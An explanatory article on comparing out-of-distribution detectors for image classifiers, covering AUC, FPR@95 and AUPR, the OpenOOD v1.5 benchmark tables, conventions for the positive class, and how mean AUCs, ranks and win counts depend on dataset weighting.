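# Comparing detectors across many datasets with AUC, average rank and win counts

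## What is a detector, and what does a table of AUC scores show?

In machine learning, a detector is a method that gives each input a score and flags the input if the score is above a cut-off. Engineers run detectors alongside a model that does some other job, such as classifying images, to catch inputs that the model should not handle normally. One large branch of this work is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which looks for inputs of a different kind from those the model learned to handle, called in-distribution (ID) inputs. A classifier that knows ten categories of photograph, such as airplanes, birds and trucks, will still pick one of the ten when shown an apple, possibly with great confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found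 that the classifier's average confidence was 91%. An OOD detector should flag both the apple and the noise. Anomaly detection, which looks for odd records in a body of data, and probes, which use the internal activations of language models, also rely on a score and a cut-off.

Researchers usually test a detector on many datasets, because a method that spots apples may miss house numbers. They report the results in a table with one score for each method on each dataset, usually a score called the AUC. To say which method is best, they summarize the table by each method's mean score, average rank or number of datasets won. How well any of these summaries supports such a claim depends first on what a single score means.

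### Scores, thresholds and flags

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in image classifiers, defines a detector as a scoring function S and a threshold λ. The function S turns an input x into a number, with higher numbers for inputs that look more out-of-distribution. The detector flags x as OOD if S(x) ≥ λ and accepts it otherwise. Some methods give higher scores to familiar inputs, and negating those scores makes them fit this rule.

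Most new methods are new choices of S. The threshold depends on the use, since the acceptable number of false alarms differs between a hospital and a photo app. Researchers usually treat OOD inputs as the positives. The true positive rate is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of ID inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate.

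Suppose a detector scores eight images. The four OOD images get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the four ID images get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Sliding the threshold down from the top gives these results:

| Threshold | OOD images flagged | ID images flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 50% | 0% |
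| 0.7 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis as the detector's threshold varies. Every curve starts at the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. A perfect detector's curve goes straight up the left side and then along the top. Scores that carry no information give, on average, the diagonal from bottom left to top right.

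### The AUC as an area and as a count of pairs

AUC, or AUROC, is the area under the ROC curve. In the example, this area divides into four strips, each 0.25 wide. The first strip has height 0.5. The top of the second slopes from 0.75 up to 1, because an OOD image and an ID image share the score 0.4 and cross the threshold together, so its average height is 0.875. The last two have height 1. The area is 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.875 + 1 + 1) = 0.844. Papers normally multiply this by 100 and report 84.4, and a difference of 1 on that scale is one point.

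A simpler calculation gives the same number. Pairing every OOD image with every ID image makes 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. The detector gets 1 point for each pair in which the OOD image has the higher score, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. The OOD images with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 are above all four ID images, which gives 8 points. The one with 0.6 is below only the ID image with 0.7, so it adds 3. The one with 0.4 is below that same ID image, ties with another and is above the other two, so it adds 2½. The total is 13½ out of 16, or 0.844.

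Each ID image contributes one strip under the curve, whose height is the share of OOD images that score above it, with ties counting half. Averaging the strip heights is therefore the same as averaging over all pairs, so the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input scores above a randomly chosen ID input, with ties counting half. It is 50 for a detector that guesses at random and 100 for one that scores every OOD input above every ID input.

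Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, made this equivalence familiar to radiologists with an example. One reader rated the CT scans of 109 patients on a five-step scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Of the patients, 51 had a disease and 58 did not, which gives 2,958 pairs. Under the counting rule, the reader's ratings scored 2,642 points, an AUC of 0.893, and the area under the plotted curve was also 0.893. The area under a smooth curve drawn through the same ratings was slightly larger, 0.911, because a five-step scale is coarse and produces many ties. Both figures are estimates from one sample of patients, and another sample would have given somewhat different ones.

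The pair count uses only the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing change to them leaves the AUC the same. For example, squaring all eight scores in the example above would leave it at 84.4. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) relies on this to rewrite its own score in a simpler form. The AUC also doesn't depend on how many inputs of each kind the test contains, though small samples make it less steady. It also stays the same if a researcher treats ID inputs as the positives instead, as long as the scores change sign too.

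Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it leaves out information needed to use a detector. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that an AUC of 100 guarantees only that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, not where that threshold lies or how much room for error there is around it. Researchers also compute AUC separately for each OOD dataset, as if the threshold could change each time, whereas a detector in use must apply one threshold to every input.

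They illustrate this with ODIN, an OOD detector for image classifiers, on a network trained to recognize the ten categories of the CIFAR-10 photographs. ODIN reached an AUC of 99.11 against one set of unfamiliar photographs (Tiny ImageNet) and 89.90 against pictures of house numbers (SVHN). They then set the threshold so that ODIN wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary images. At that threshold it missed 4.3% of the unfamiliar photographs and 50.9% of the house numbers, even though an AUC of 89.90 means that it ranked nearly 90% of random pairs of an ordinary image and a house number correctly.

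### FPR@95 and AUPR

Papers often report two other figures next to the AUC. One is FPR@95, the false positive rate at the threshold that catches at least 95% of the positives. It corresponds to a single point near the top of the ROC curve, and lower is better. With four OOD images, catching at least 95% means catching all of them, so the threshold in the example must drop to 0.4 and the FPR@95 is 50%.

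AUPR is the area under a different curve, which plots precision (the share of flagged inputs that really are positive) against the share of positives caught. One common way to calculate it is to average the precision at each threshold that catches another positive. In the example those precisions are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/6, which gives an AUPR of 0.85. If each ID image is replaced by ten copies of itself, the AUC and the FPR@95 don't change, but each false alarm becomes ten, so the last two precisions fall to 3/13 and 4/24 and the AUPR drops to 0.60. Anyone who expects positives to be rare may well want a measure that changes in this way, but it means that AUPR figures from tests with different proportions of positives are not comparable.

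AUPR also depends on which class counts as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a CIFAR-10 classifier against photographs of scenes and reported an AUC of 95. The AUPR was 97 with the OOD images as positives and 89 with the ID images as positives. A random detector would have scored 67 and 33, since its AUPR is roughly the share of positives in the test.

FPR@95 also depends on which class is treated as positive. One made-up detector that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues use as an illustration has an FPR@95 of 46% if OOD inputs are the positives and 80% if ID inputs are. They found that papers differ in which convention they use, and some don't state it. The figures below, like Zhang and colleagues' benchmark as a whole, treat OOD inputs as positive.

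These measures can disagree with the AUC. Three of the made-up detectors share an AUC of 84.68, but their FPR@95 ranges from 46% to 63% and their AUPR from 64 to 88. Detectors with the same AUC can therefore differ in ways that matter to someone who has to pick a threshold. The AUC is still the main measure for comparing detectors, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found no OOD detection paper that omitted it.

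### A results matrix with five methods

A dataset pair is one ID dataset tested against one OOD dataset, and each method gets one AUC per pair. A results matrix lists these AUCs with one row per method and one column per dataset or group of datasets. The matrix below shows five rows from the main table in *OpenOOD v1.5*.

All five methods work on an image classifier that has already finished its training. Such a classifier first turns an image into a long list of numbers, its features, and then turns the features into one raw number per class, the logits. A function called softmax converts the logits into class probabilities that add up to 1. The methods differ in which of these quantities they score:

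- MSP, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, scores the highest class probability, and a low maximum points to an OOD input.
- TempScale scores the same maximum after dividing all the logits by a constant, the temperature.
- EBO, an energy score, takes the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, and a low value points to an OOD input.
- RMDS scores how far the features lie from the nearest class, minus how far they lie from the training data taken as a whole.
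- VIM scores how much of the feature list falls outside the main directions of the training data, rescales that amount, and subtracts the EBO quantity.

Ren, Fort and colleagues introduced the subtraction in RMDS in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021). They noticed that plain distance adds up many directions in which ID and OOD features look alike, which hides the few directions in which they differ. Subtracting the overall distance cancels most of what the similar directions contribute. On one dataset pair, with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, this raised the AUC from 74.91 to 81.01.

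TempScale is a smaller change that divides the logits by a constant. This never affects which class ranks first for an image, but it can affect which of two images has the higher maximum probability. The AUC can change only when images are reordered in this way.

| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
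|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 | 90.73 | 80.27 | 77.76 | 83.34 | 90.13 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| RMDS | 89.80 | 92.20 | 80.15 | 82.92 | 82.57 | 88.06 | 76.99 | 86.38 |
| VIM | 88.68 | 93.48 | 74.98 | 81.70 | 78.68 | 91.26 | 72.08 | 92.68 |
| EBO | 87.58 | 91.21 | 80.91 | 79.77 | 82.50 | 90.86 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| TempScale | 88.09 | 90.97 | 80.90 | 78.74 | 83.69 | 90.82 | 77.14 | 87.56 |

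The name at the top of each column is the ID dataset. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. ImageNet-1K contains larger photographs in 1,000 categories, and ImageNet-200 covers 200 of those categories. "Near" means near-OOD datasets, which resemble the ID data and are hard to tell from it. "Far" means far-OOD datasets, which differ clearly from the ID data and should be easier to detect.

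Each column already averages AUCs over multiple OOD datasets. The CIFAR-10 near column combines two, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 far column combines four: handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The table's eight columns cover 22 dataset pairs. RMDS's 89.80 in the first column means that, averaged over two OOD datasets, an OOD image gets a higher score than a CIFAR-10 image in about 90 out of 100 image pairs. The column does not show whether the two AUCs behind that average are nearly equal or several points apart.

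Comparing figures down a column is safer than comparing them along a row. The five methods in a column are tested on the same images with the same classifier, so a gap between two of them comes from how they score the images. The task changes along a row, and the drop in MSP's AUC from 90.73 on CIFAR-10 far to 77.76 on CIFAR-100 far has at least as much to do with the harder ID dataset as with MSP. Far groups are also not easier than near groups for every method. On CIFAR-100, three of the five (MSP, EBO and TempScale) do worse on the far group.

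The order of the methods also changes from column to column. VIM has the best of the five scores on ImageNet-1K far, by more than three points, and the worst on ImageNet-1K near, by almost four. Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods and likewise found that none was best on every benchmark.

These five rows make a good worked example because the arithmetic is simple and the methods' order changes from column to column. They date from 2023 and do not include the best methods from then or now. In the same table, KNN, which compares an image's features with those of its nearest neighbours in the training data, reaches 90.64 on CIFAR-10 near, and ASH, which strips out most of the activations in a late layer, reaches 95.74 on ImageNet-1K far. Each beats all five methods in that column. More recently, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) describes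 an adjustment that improves RMDS on near-OOD data.

To compare the methods overall, a researcher has to reduce these forty AUCs to one number per method. Taking the mean of a method's eight AUCs preserves the size of every gap, so one very large gap can count for more than several small ones. Average rank replaces each AUC with the method's rank in that column, where 1 is the highest, and averages the ranks. The researcher can also count wins. A method gets an outright win in a column if it has the best score in the comparison pool, the set of methods the researcher chose to include. It gets a pairwise win if it scores higher than one other named method. Wins count equally regardless of margin, so EBO gets a pairwise win over TempScale on CIFAR-100 near with 80.91 against 80.90.

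## How are out-of-distribution detection results usually reported?

Before averaging or ranking AUCs, researchers have to choose datasets, measures and a number of training runs. In OOD detection, they mostly take these choices from a few earlier papers and the OpenOOD benchmark. Papers follow different conventions, including on which class counts as positive, so some published figures can't be compared.

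### How AUC, AUPR and FPR@95 became standard

Hendrycks and Gimpel set the pattern for reporting results in 2016. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" and made detectors easier to test by reusing existing datasets, with one as in-distribution and another as out-of-distribution (OOD). They rejected accuracy as a measure because a detector that never flags anything is highly accurate when OOD inputs are rare. Instead, they reported AUC, which needs no threshold, and AUPR, which accounts for how rare the positives are.

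They also ran a Wilcoxon rank-sum test and found that their AUCs differed clearly from those of random guessing. Beating random guessing is a low standard, since a detector can do so by a wide margin and still be worse than its rivals.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) added FPR@95 to the reported metrics. Its detector, ODIN, divides the logits by a temperature and changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top class probability. This change tends to raise that probability more for ID images than for OOD images. With a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on crops from Tiny ImageNet, ODIN raised AUC from MSP's 95.3 to 99.1 and cut FPR@95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. The paper's abstract gives the FPR@95 figures. When most AUCs are close to 100, FPR@95 can make the remaining differences much easier to see.

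Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) trained classifiers to be unsure about a large collection of unrelated images, then tested them on other OOD datasets. Their paper, *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, has one line of results for each in-distribution (ID) dataset rather than one for each dataset pair. Each line is an average over all the OOD test sets and ten runs, and the results for single datasets are in an appendix. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, their training raised the mean AUC of maximum softmax probability (MSP) from 89.3 to 97.8 and lowered its mean FPR@95 from 34.9% to 9.5%.

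### The OpenOOD protocol

Researchers still chose their own test datasets. Zhang and colleagues charted the settings of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent pattern. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, complained that some papers reported results only on datasets where their method did well. They also thought that gains on nearly solved datasets, such as from 99.2 to 99.4, were no longer valuable.

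Their benchmark, OpenOOD v1, ran 35 methods from OOD detection and neighbouring fields in one code base. It divided the OOD datasets into near and far groups and made AUC the main measure. Each figure came from a single training run. Version 1.5, by Zhang and colleagues, is stricter, and its protocol has five steps:

1. **Split the ID data.** For CIFAR-10, the classifier trains on 50,000 images. Of the 10,000 official test images, 9,000 serve as the ID test set and 1,000 are for validation. For ImageNet-1K the split is 45,000 and 5,000.
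2. **Choose near-OOD and far-OOD test sets.** For CIFAR-10, these are the two near and four far datasets named earlier. For ImageNet, the near group is SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 other categories) and NINCO (5,879 images that its makers selected by hand). The far group is iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.
3. **Tune on separate OOD images.** Many detectors have adjustable settings. The researcher picks the setting with the best AUC on OOD validation images: 1,000 from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR benchmarks and 1,763 from OpenImage-O for ImageNet. Their categories do not appear in the test sets.
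4. **Train three times.** Each method gets three independent training runs. ImageNet-1K is the exception, with one run, and there the post-hoc methods (those that work on a finished classifier) use a ready-made network.
5. **Average.** The researcher computes one AUC for each OOD dataset, averages within each group, and reports the mean and standard deviation over the runs.

In the v1.5 table, MSP scores 88.03 ± 0.25 on CIFAR-10 near-OOD. That figure averages six AUCs, from two OOD datasets and three classifiers. The eight columns of a complete row combine 56 AUCs. The ± shows how much a group average varies when the classifier is retrained, but doesn't cover how it would vary with other OOD datasets. The ImageNet-1K columns have no ±.

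The tuning step is much fairer than what came before, but its validation images come from Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O, which also supply test images. A detector's settings can therefore still suit how those collections were put together.

The near and far groups also mean different things in different columns. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues grouped the datasets by content, with other photographs of objects as near and digits and textures as far. ImageNet's 1,000 categories are too varied for that, so they looked at how well detectors did on each OOD dataset and called the hard ones near. They then point to the large gap between near and far AUCs on ImageNet as a sign that the groups differ in difficulty, which is partly circular because they formed those groups by difficulty. The labels have also changed over time. For ImageNet, Yang and colleagues had kept iNaturalist and OpenImage-O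 separate from their far group of textures, digits and house numbers, but both datasets are far in v1.5.

### No method wins throughout

Three post-hoc methods, KNN, ASH and ReAct, illustrate why Zhang and colleagues found no overall winner. KNN and ASH appeared earlier. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before the classifier computes its logits. MSP is the baseline.

| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
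|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 | 90.73 | 80.27 | 77.76 | 83.34 | 90.13 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| ReAct | 87.11 | 90.42 | 80.77 | 80.39 | 81.87 | 92.31 | 77.38 | 93.67 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 78.49 | 78.20 | 80.58 | 82.38 | 93.90 | 78.17 | 95.74 |
| KNN | 90.64 | 92.96 | 80.18 | 82.40 | 81.57 | 93.16 | 71.10 | 90.18 |

ASH and ReAct rank first and second in both ImageNet-1K columns, but on CIFAR-10 both score below MSP, ASH by more than 12 points. KNN has the best near-OOD score of any post-hoc method on CIFAR-10, but its near-OOD score on ImageNet-1K is almost five points below MSP's.

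On ImageNet-200 far, though, KNN is within a point of ASH, and on ImageNet-200 near both score below MSP, so it would be too simple to call KNN a method for small datasets and ASH a method for large ones. Zhang and colleagues claim only that methods like KNN show no clear advantage on large datasets.

The ranking of whole families of methods also depends on the dataset. LogitNorm, which changes how the classifier trains, scores 92.33 and 96.74 on CIFAR-10, well above any post-hoc method. On ImageNet-1K near it scores 74.62, below MSP, and post-hoc methods hold the top places in both ImageNet-1K columns. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of a winner partly to developers testing their methods inconsistently. Developers who test a method mainly on one kind of dataset are unlikely to notice that it fails on another.

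### Errors that the protocol was meant to stop

ODIN's original experiments have three of the problems that Zhang and colleagues wanted to remove. One is tuning on images from the OOD datasets used for testing. Liang and colleagues tried ten temperatures and 21 sizes of pixel change. For each OOD dataset, they set aside 1,000 images, chose the combination with the lowest FPR@95 on them, and tested on the rest. ODIN could therefore use different settings for each OOD dataset, but someone running a detector in practice doesn't have a sample of the unexpected inputs in advance. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant, but Hendrycks and colleagues declined to compare their figures directly with ODIN's because they had not tuned to the test data.

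Overlapping classes are another problem. Some Tiny ImageNet images show objects from CIFAR-10 categories. A detector that accepts such an image is right, but the test counts it as a miss. For this reason, OpenOOD v1.5 removes 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 images of scenes. Overlap can also unfairly help methods that train on sample OOD images. In v1, the categories of those images overlapped with the OOD test categories, so the classifier could learn to recognize those test categories. Version 1.5 uses OOD training images from 597 categories that appear in none of the OOD test sets.

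The remaining problem is image artefacts. Liang and colleagues shrank large photographs to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels, which left visible traces. A detector can flag these images because of the traces rather than their unfamiliar content, so Zhang and colleagues left those datasets out. They also object to ImageNet-O, which v1 had used, because its makers selected images that fool MSP on one particular network.

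In its original paper, ODIN had a higher AUC than MSP on every dataset pair in the main table. Under the new v1.5 protocol, it scores lower than MSP on both CIFAR-10 columns (82.87 against 88.03, and 87.96 against 90.73) but still scores higher on the ImageNet-1K far-OOD column (89.47 against 85.23). The tuning, the datasets and the network all changed, so the comparison can't show which change mattered most.

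Researchers were still checking the standard datasets in 2026. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) audits 24 common dataset pairs for one kind of leak from the data used to fit the detector. The check gave the correct answer for 23 pairs and raised no false alarms on the 18 far-OOD pairs, so the usual way of pairing datasets doesn't seem to cause that leak. Overlap between datasets remains a concern. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) compares its new OOD benchmark with several others, including a merged set of cleaned images from 11 older datasets. The NINCO team had checked samples of those datasets for ImageNet categories.

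### Which class is positive?

If OOD inputs are the positives, FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags as OOD when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. If ID inputs are the positives, it is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. The two versions use different thresholds and count errors on different inputs.

Detectors with the same AUC can make different errors. Suppose a test has 100 ID and 100 OOD images. Detector A scores 90 of the OOD images above every ID image and the other 10 below every ID image. Detector B scores 90 of the ID images below every OOD image and the other 10 above every OOD image. Both detectors rank 90% of the ID-OOD pairs correctly, so both have an AUC of 90.

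| Detector | AUC | FPR@95, OOD positive | FPR@95, ID positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 100% | 10% |
| B | 90 | 10% | 100% |

To catch 95 OOD images, A has to lower its threshold below the score of every ID image, so it flags all the ID images too. To accept 95 ID images, it lets through only the 10 low-scoring OOD images. The reverse is true for B. A reader who takes A's figure from a paper with one convention and B's from a paper with the other could conclude that the detectors are equally good or equally useless.

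The main sources of the field's conventions disagree on whether in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD) examples are the positive class. Liang and colleagues treat ID as positive, and Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD as positive. Yang and colleagues chose ID for OpenOOD v1, and Zhang and colleagues switched to OOD for v1.5. Zhang and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Gimpel as a precedent, although Hendrycks and Gimpel call the ID examples positive in their image tests and then report AUPR with each class as positive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that FPR@95 refers to different measures in OpenOOD v1 and in the paper that introduced VIM.

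The same conflict appears in recent papers. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier to keep its less likely classes in a consistent order and flags images that break the order. It uses the OpenOOD setup, and its AUCs for older methods match the v1.5 table to the second decimal, but it defines FPR@95 with ID as positive, the opposite of v1.5. AUC is the same under both definitions, so the matching AUCs don't show which one was used for the FPR@95 columns. Anyone adding a new method to the table would have to find out first.

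Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoid the ambiguity by defining the measure as the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Han, He and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, report both versions and note that the results differ significantly. They explain that someone might prefer ID as positive because valuable plankton are rare in images from the sea and most of the rest is noise, so a monitoring system should above all keep the plankton.

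*Dual Feature Decoupling for Fine-Grained OOD Detection* (2026) reports TNR95, which it defines as the share of negatives correctly identified at a specificity of 95%. Specificity is the share of negatives correctly identified, so by that wording TNR95 would always be 95%. TNR95 usually means the true negative rate when the true positive rate is 95%, which equals 100% minus FPR@95.

### What papers reported in 2025 and 2026

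The table below lists some of these recent papers alongside the earlier ones. It also includes *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

| Source | Positive class for FPR@95 | Repeats and averages |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | ID | one row per dataset pair, no average |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | OOD | mean over OOD datasets and ten runs |
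| Yang and colleagues | ID | one training run |
| Zhang and colleagues | OOD | near and far means, three runs except on ImageNet-1K |
| Han and colleagues | both | three runs, best network for each method |
| Denipitiyage and colleagues | ID | near and far means, three runs, then a mean over ID datasets |
| *OOD-RL-Bench* | OOD | mean over 20 episodes |
| Wang and Xiao | OOD | near and far means, mostly three runs |

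The recent papers usually report AUC and FPR@95. Most no longer report AUPR, one of the two original measures. Wang and Xiao, Denipitiyage and colleagues, and Han and colleagues all omit it. Han and colleagues also report FPR@99, the false positive rate when the detector catches 99% of the positives.

Near and far groups are also common, and some papers adapt them to their subject. Han and colleagues use rarer plankton as near-OOD and have two far groups, one of bubbles and particles in the water and one of ordinary test datasets such as CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues applied the same format to CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images and their captions. CLIP did much better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier on the far group, but the near results were mixed. Only two simple detectors in their collection worked with CLIP, so they thought it was too early to draw a conclusion.

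Three training runs have become normal where training takes little compute. With large networks, the repeats may measure something other than variation between training runs. On ImageNet-1K, Wang and Xiao keep one network and draw three different samples of training images for their detector to use as reference points, so the ± excludes variation between networks. Han and colleagues train each of nine network types three times, then report each plankton detector's results on the network where it did best. Two detectors in their table may therefore be scoring images with different classifiers, whereas the post-hoc methods in any one column of the v1.5 table use the same classifiers.

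Most papers also average over the groups or datasets, but they don't all do it in the same way. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) tabulates results on the five OOD datasets that v1.5 uses for ImageNet, along with their plain mean. VIM has the highest mean, 90.31, just ahead of GEN, a score based on the entropy of the class probabilities, with 90.17. Three of the five datasets are far-OOD in v1.5, so the plain mean gives the far group more weight than the near group. If the two groups are weighted equally, by averaging within each group first and then averaging the two results, GEN leads by 89.26 to 89.15, because VIM is better on the far group and GEN on the near group.

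Authors often rest their main claim on such an average. Denipitiyage and colleagues write that RankOOD is consistently among the top two methods on near-OOD data. Its mean AUC over three ID datasets, 85.39, is the second highest of the 21 methods in their main table. On the individual datasets, its AUC ranks first on ImageNet-200, seventh on CIFAR-10 and tenth on CIFAR-100. Its FPR@95 ranks first, fifth and second on the same datasets, which supports the claim better. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) says more openly that its method isn't the best on every OOD dataset, and argues instead from a "competitive and stable average performance".

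Nearly all of these tables use bold type for good results, but the criterion varies. Zhang and colleagues bold the best method within each family, and Denipitiyage and colleagues bold the top five in each column. *Exploiting Local Flatness* bolds the best result and underlines the second and third. In every case the mark depends only on a method's rank in the column.

Less commonly, papers name the best detector for each dataset. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* lists the best of 21 detectors on each OOD dataset to compare how hard the datasets are. The best detector varies by dataset, and on one dataset NAC has the lowest FPR@95 (48.2%) but GEN has the highest AUC (83.3). *OOD-RL-Bench* selects the best detector for each type of anomaly, once by AUC and once by FPR@95, and reports both figures for each selection.

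Formal average ranks and tests between methods are rare. Zhang and colleagues, Denipitiyage and colleagues, and Wang and Xiao do not use them in their main comparisons. Ranks and wins appear in the discussion instead. For example, Wang and Xiao note that one older detector is slightly stronger than their baseline on four of eight near and far tasks. In one experiment, Wang and Xiao made 15 runs, three in each of five settings, and a statistic they had proposed correctly predicted whether AUC would rise or fall in 14 of them. Because the runs within a setting shared validation images, they call the result descriptive evidence and warn against treating it as 15 independent datasets or as a significance test.

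## What does an AUC averaged over datasets tell the reader?

A mean AUC is still the chance that the detector scores a random OOD input above a random in-distribution (ID) input, with ties counting half. But the inputs come from a dataset pair chosen by picking a column of the results matrix at random, then one of the OOD datasets behind it. A plain mean makes every column equally likely, which is a choice of weights even if it wasn't deliberate.

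### Different weights, different winners

The table below summarizes the five-method example from Zhang and colleagues in four ways. "All columns" is the plain mean of the eight columns. "All pairs" gives equal weight to each of the 22 dataset pairs. The last two use only the near-OOD or only the far-OOD columns.

| Method | All columns | All pairs | Near only | Far only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMDS | 84.88 | 85.58 | 82.38 | 87.39 |
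| EBO | 84.77 | 85.39 | 81.72 | 87.83 |
| TempScale | 84.74 | 85.16 | 82.46 | 87.02 |
| VIM | 84.19 | 85.52 | 78.61 | 89.78 |
| MSP | 83.94 | 84.33 | 81.92 | 85.96 |

RMDS has the highest plain mean, but the top three methods are within 0.15 points of each other. EBO would have the highest mean if it gained 0.9 points in any one column.

Averaging over pairs instead of columns moves VIM from fourth place to second. Each ID dataset has two near-OOD datasets, but CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have four far-OOD datasets each and the two ImageNet benchmarks have three each. Far-OOD results therefore make up 64% of the mean over pairs but only 50% of the mean over columns, which helps VIM because it does best on far-OOD data.

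If the four ID datasets count equally and only the near-OOD share of the weight changes, four of the five methods can come first. VIM leads when the near-OOD share is below about 38.5%, EBO from there to 40%, RMDS from 40% to about 83%, and TempScale above that. MSP can't lead under any weighting, because TempScale beats it in all eight columns. That result is much more robust than RMDS's first place, but the plain means don't show the difference.

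### Demšar's objections to averaging

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, argued against averaging scores across datasets. He surveyed papers from a leading machine learning conference between 1999 and 2003 and found that at most 10% of the relevant papers each year averaged scores this way. He took this as a sign that researchers generally found such averages meaningless. OOD researchers now average routinely, so his objections matter more for their work than for the field he surveyed.

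One objection to averaging is that scores from different datasets may not measure the same thing on the same scale. Demšar quotes Webb's remark that "it is debatable whether error rates in different domains are commensurable". AUC at least has the same definition on every dataset. Differences in difficulty also cancel out when every method is run on the same datasets, because the difference between two methods' mean AUCs equals the mean of their differences on each dataset.

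The harder problem is that a point on one dataset may not matter as much as a point on another. The gap between the best and worst of the five methods is 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 near and 7.5 points on ImageNet-1K far. Both datasets have equal weight in the mean, but ImageNet-1K far can change a method's position much more. The AUCs alone can't show whether that larger influence is justified. The methods may differ more there in a way that users would notice, or the dataset may just happen to spread them out.

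Demšar's other objection is that an excellent score on one dataset can make up for poor scores elsewhere, and a total failure on one can outweigh decent results on the rest. Both happen in the OpenOOD results. VIM's mean is above MSP's only because of ImageNet-1K far, where it leads by 7.45 points. Over the other seven columns, VIM averages 82.98 and MSP 83.75. ASH, which removes most of a late layer's activations, averages 82.84 over all eight columns, lower than any of the five methods in the table. Without the two CIFAR-10 columns, where it does very badly, its mean is 84.83, higher than all five.

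ASH's mean AUC may not be misleading. Someone who needs a detector that works on any image classifier should worry about a method that falls 12 points behind the baseline on one of them, though this shouldn't matter to someone who will only use ImageNet classifiers. Demšar allows that averaging may suit some purposes, but thinks people usually prefer a method that does well on as many problems as possible.

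He also makes an exception for related problems, such as medical databases for one disease from several institutions. By that standard, a mean over OOD datasets for a single ID dataset is fairly easy to defend, since one detector could plausibly receive inputs from all of them. A mean over CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K is harder to defend because it combines results from different classifiers used for different tasks.

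A mean is easiest to justify when its weights come from a stated mix of uses rather than from the number of datasets a benchmark happens to include. Suppose a company runs an ImageNet-1K classifier and expects nine in ten unfamiliar images to be far-OOD. With those weights, VIM has the highest mean, 90.6, and EBO is second with 88.1. If nine in ten are near-OOD instead, TempScale leads with 78.2 and VIM is last with 74.1. A mean also reflects the size of each gap, so EBO's lead of 0.01 over TempScale on CIFAR-100 near-OOD has almost no effect on their means, as it should.

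### A point near 100 is not like a point near 60

Subtracting an AUC from 100 gives the percentage of ID-OOD pairs that the detector ranks wrongly, with ties counting half. A rise from 98 to 99 halves this error, from 2% to 1%, while a rise from 60 to 61 removes one mistake in forty, taking the error from 40% to 39%. Both gains raise the mean AUC by the same amount, since each corrects one pair in every hundred.

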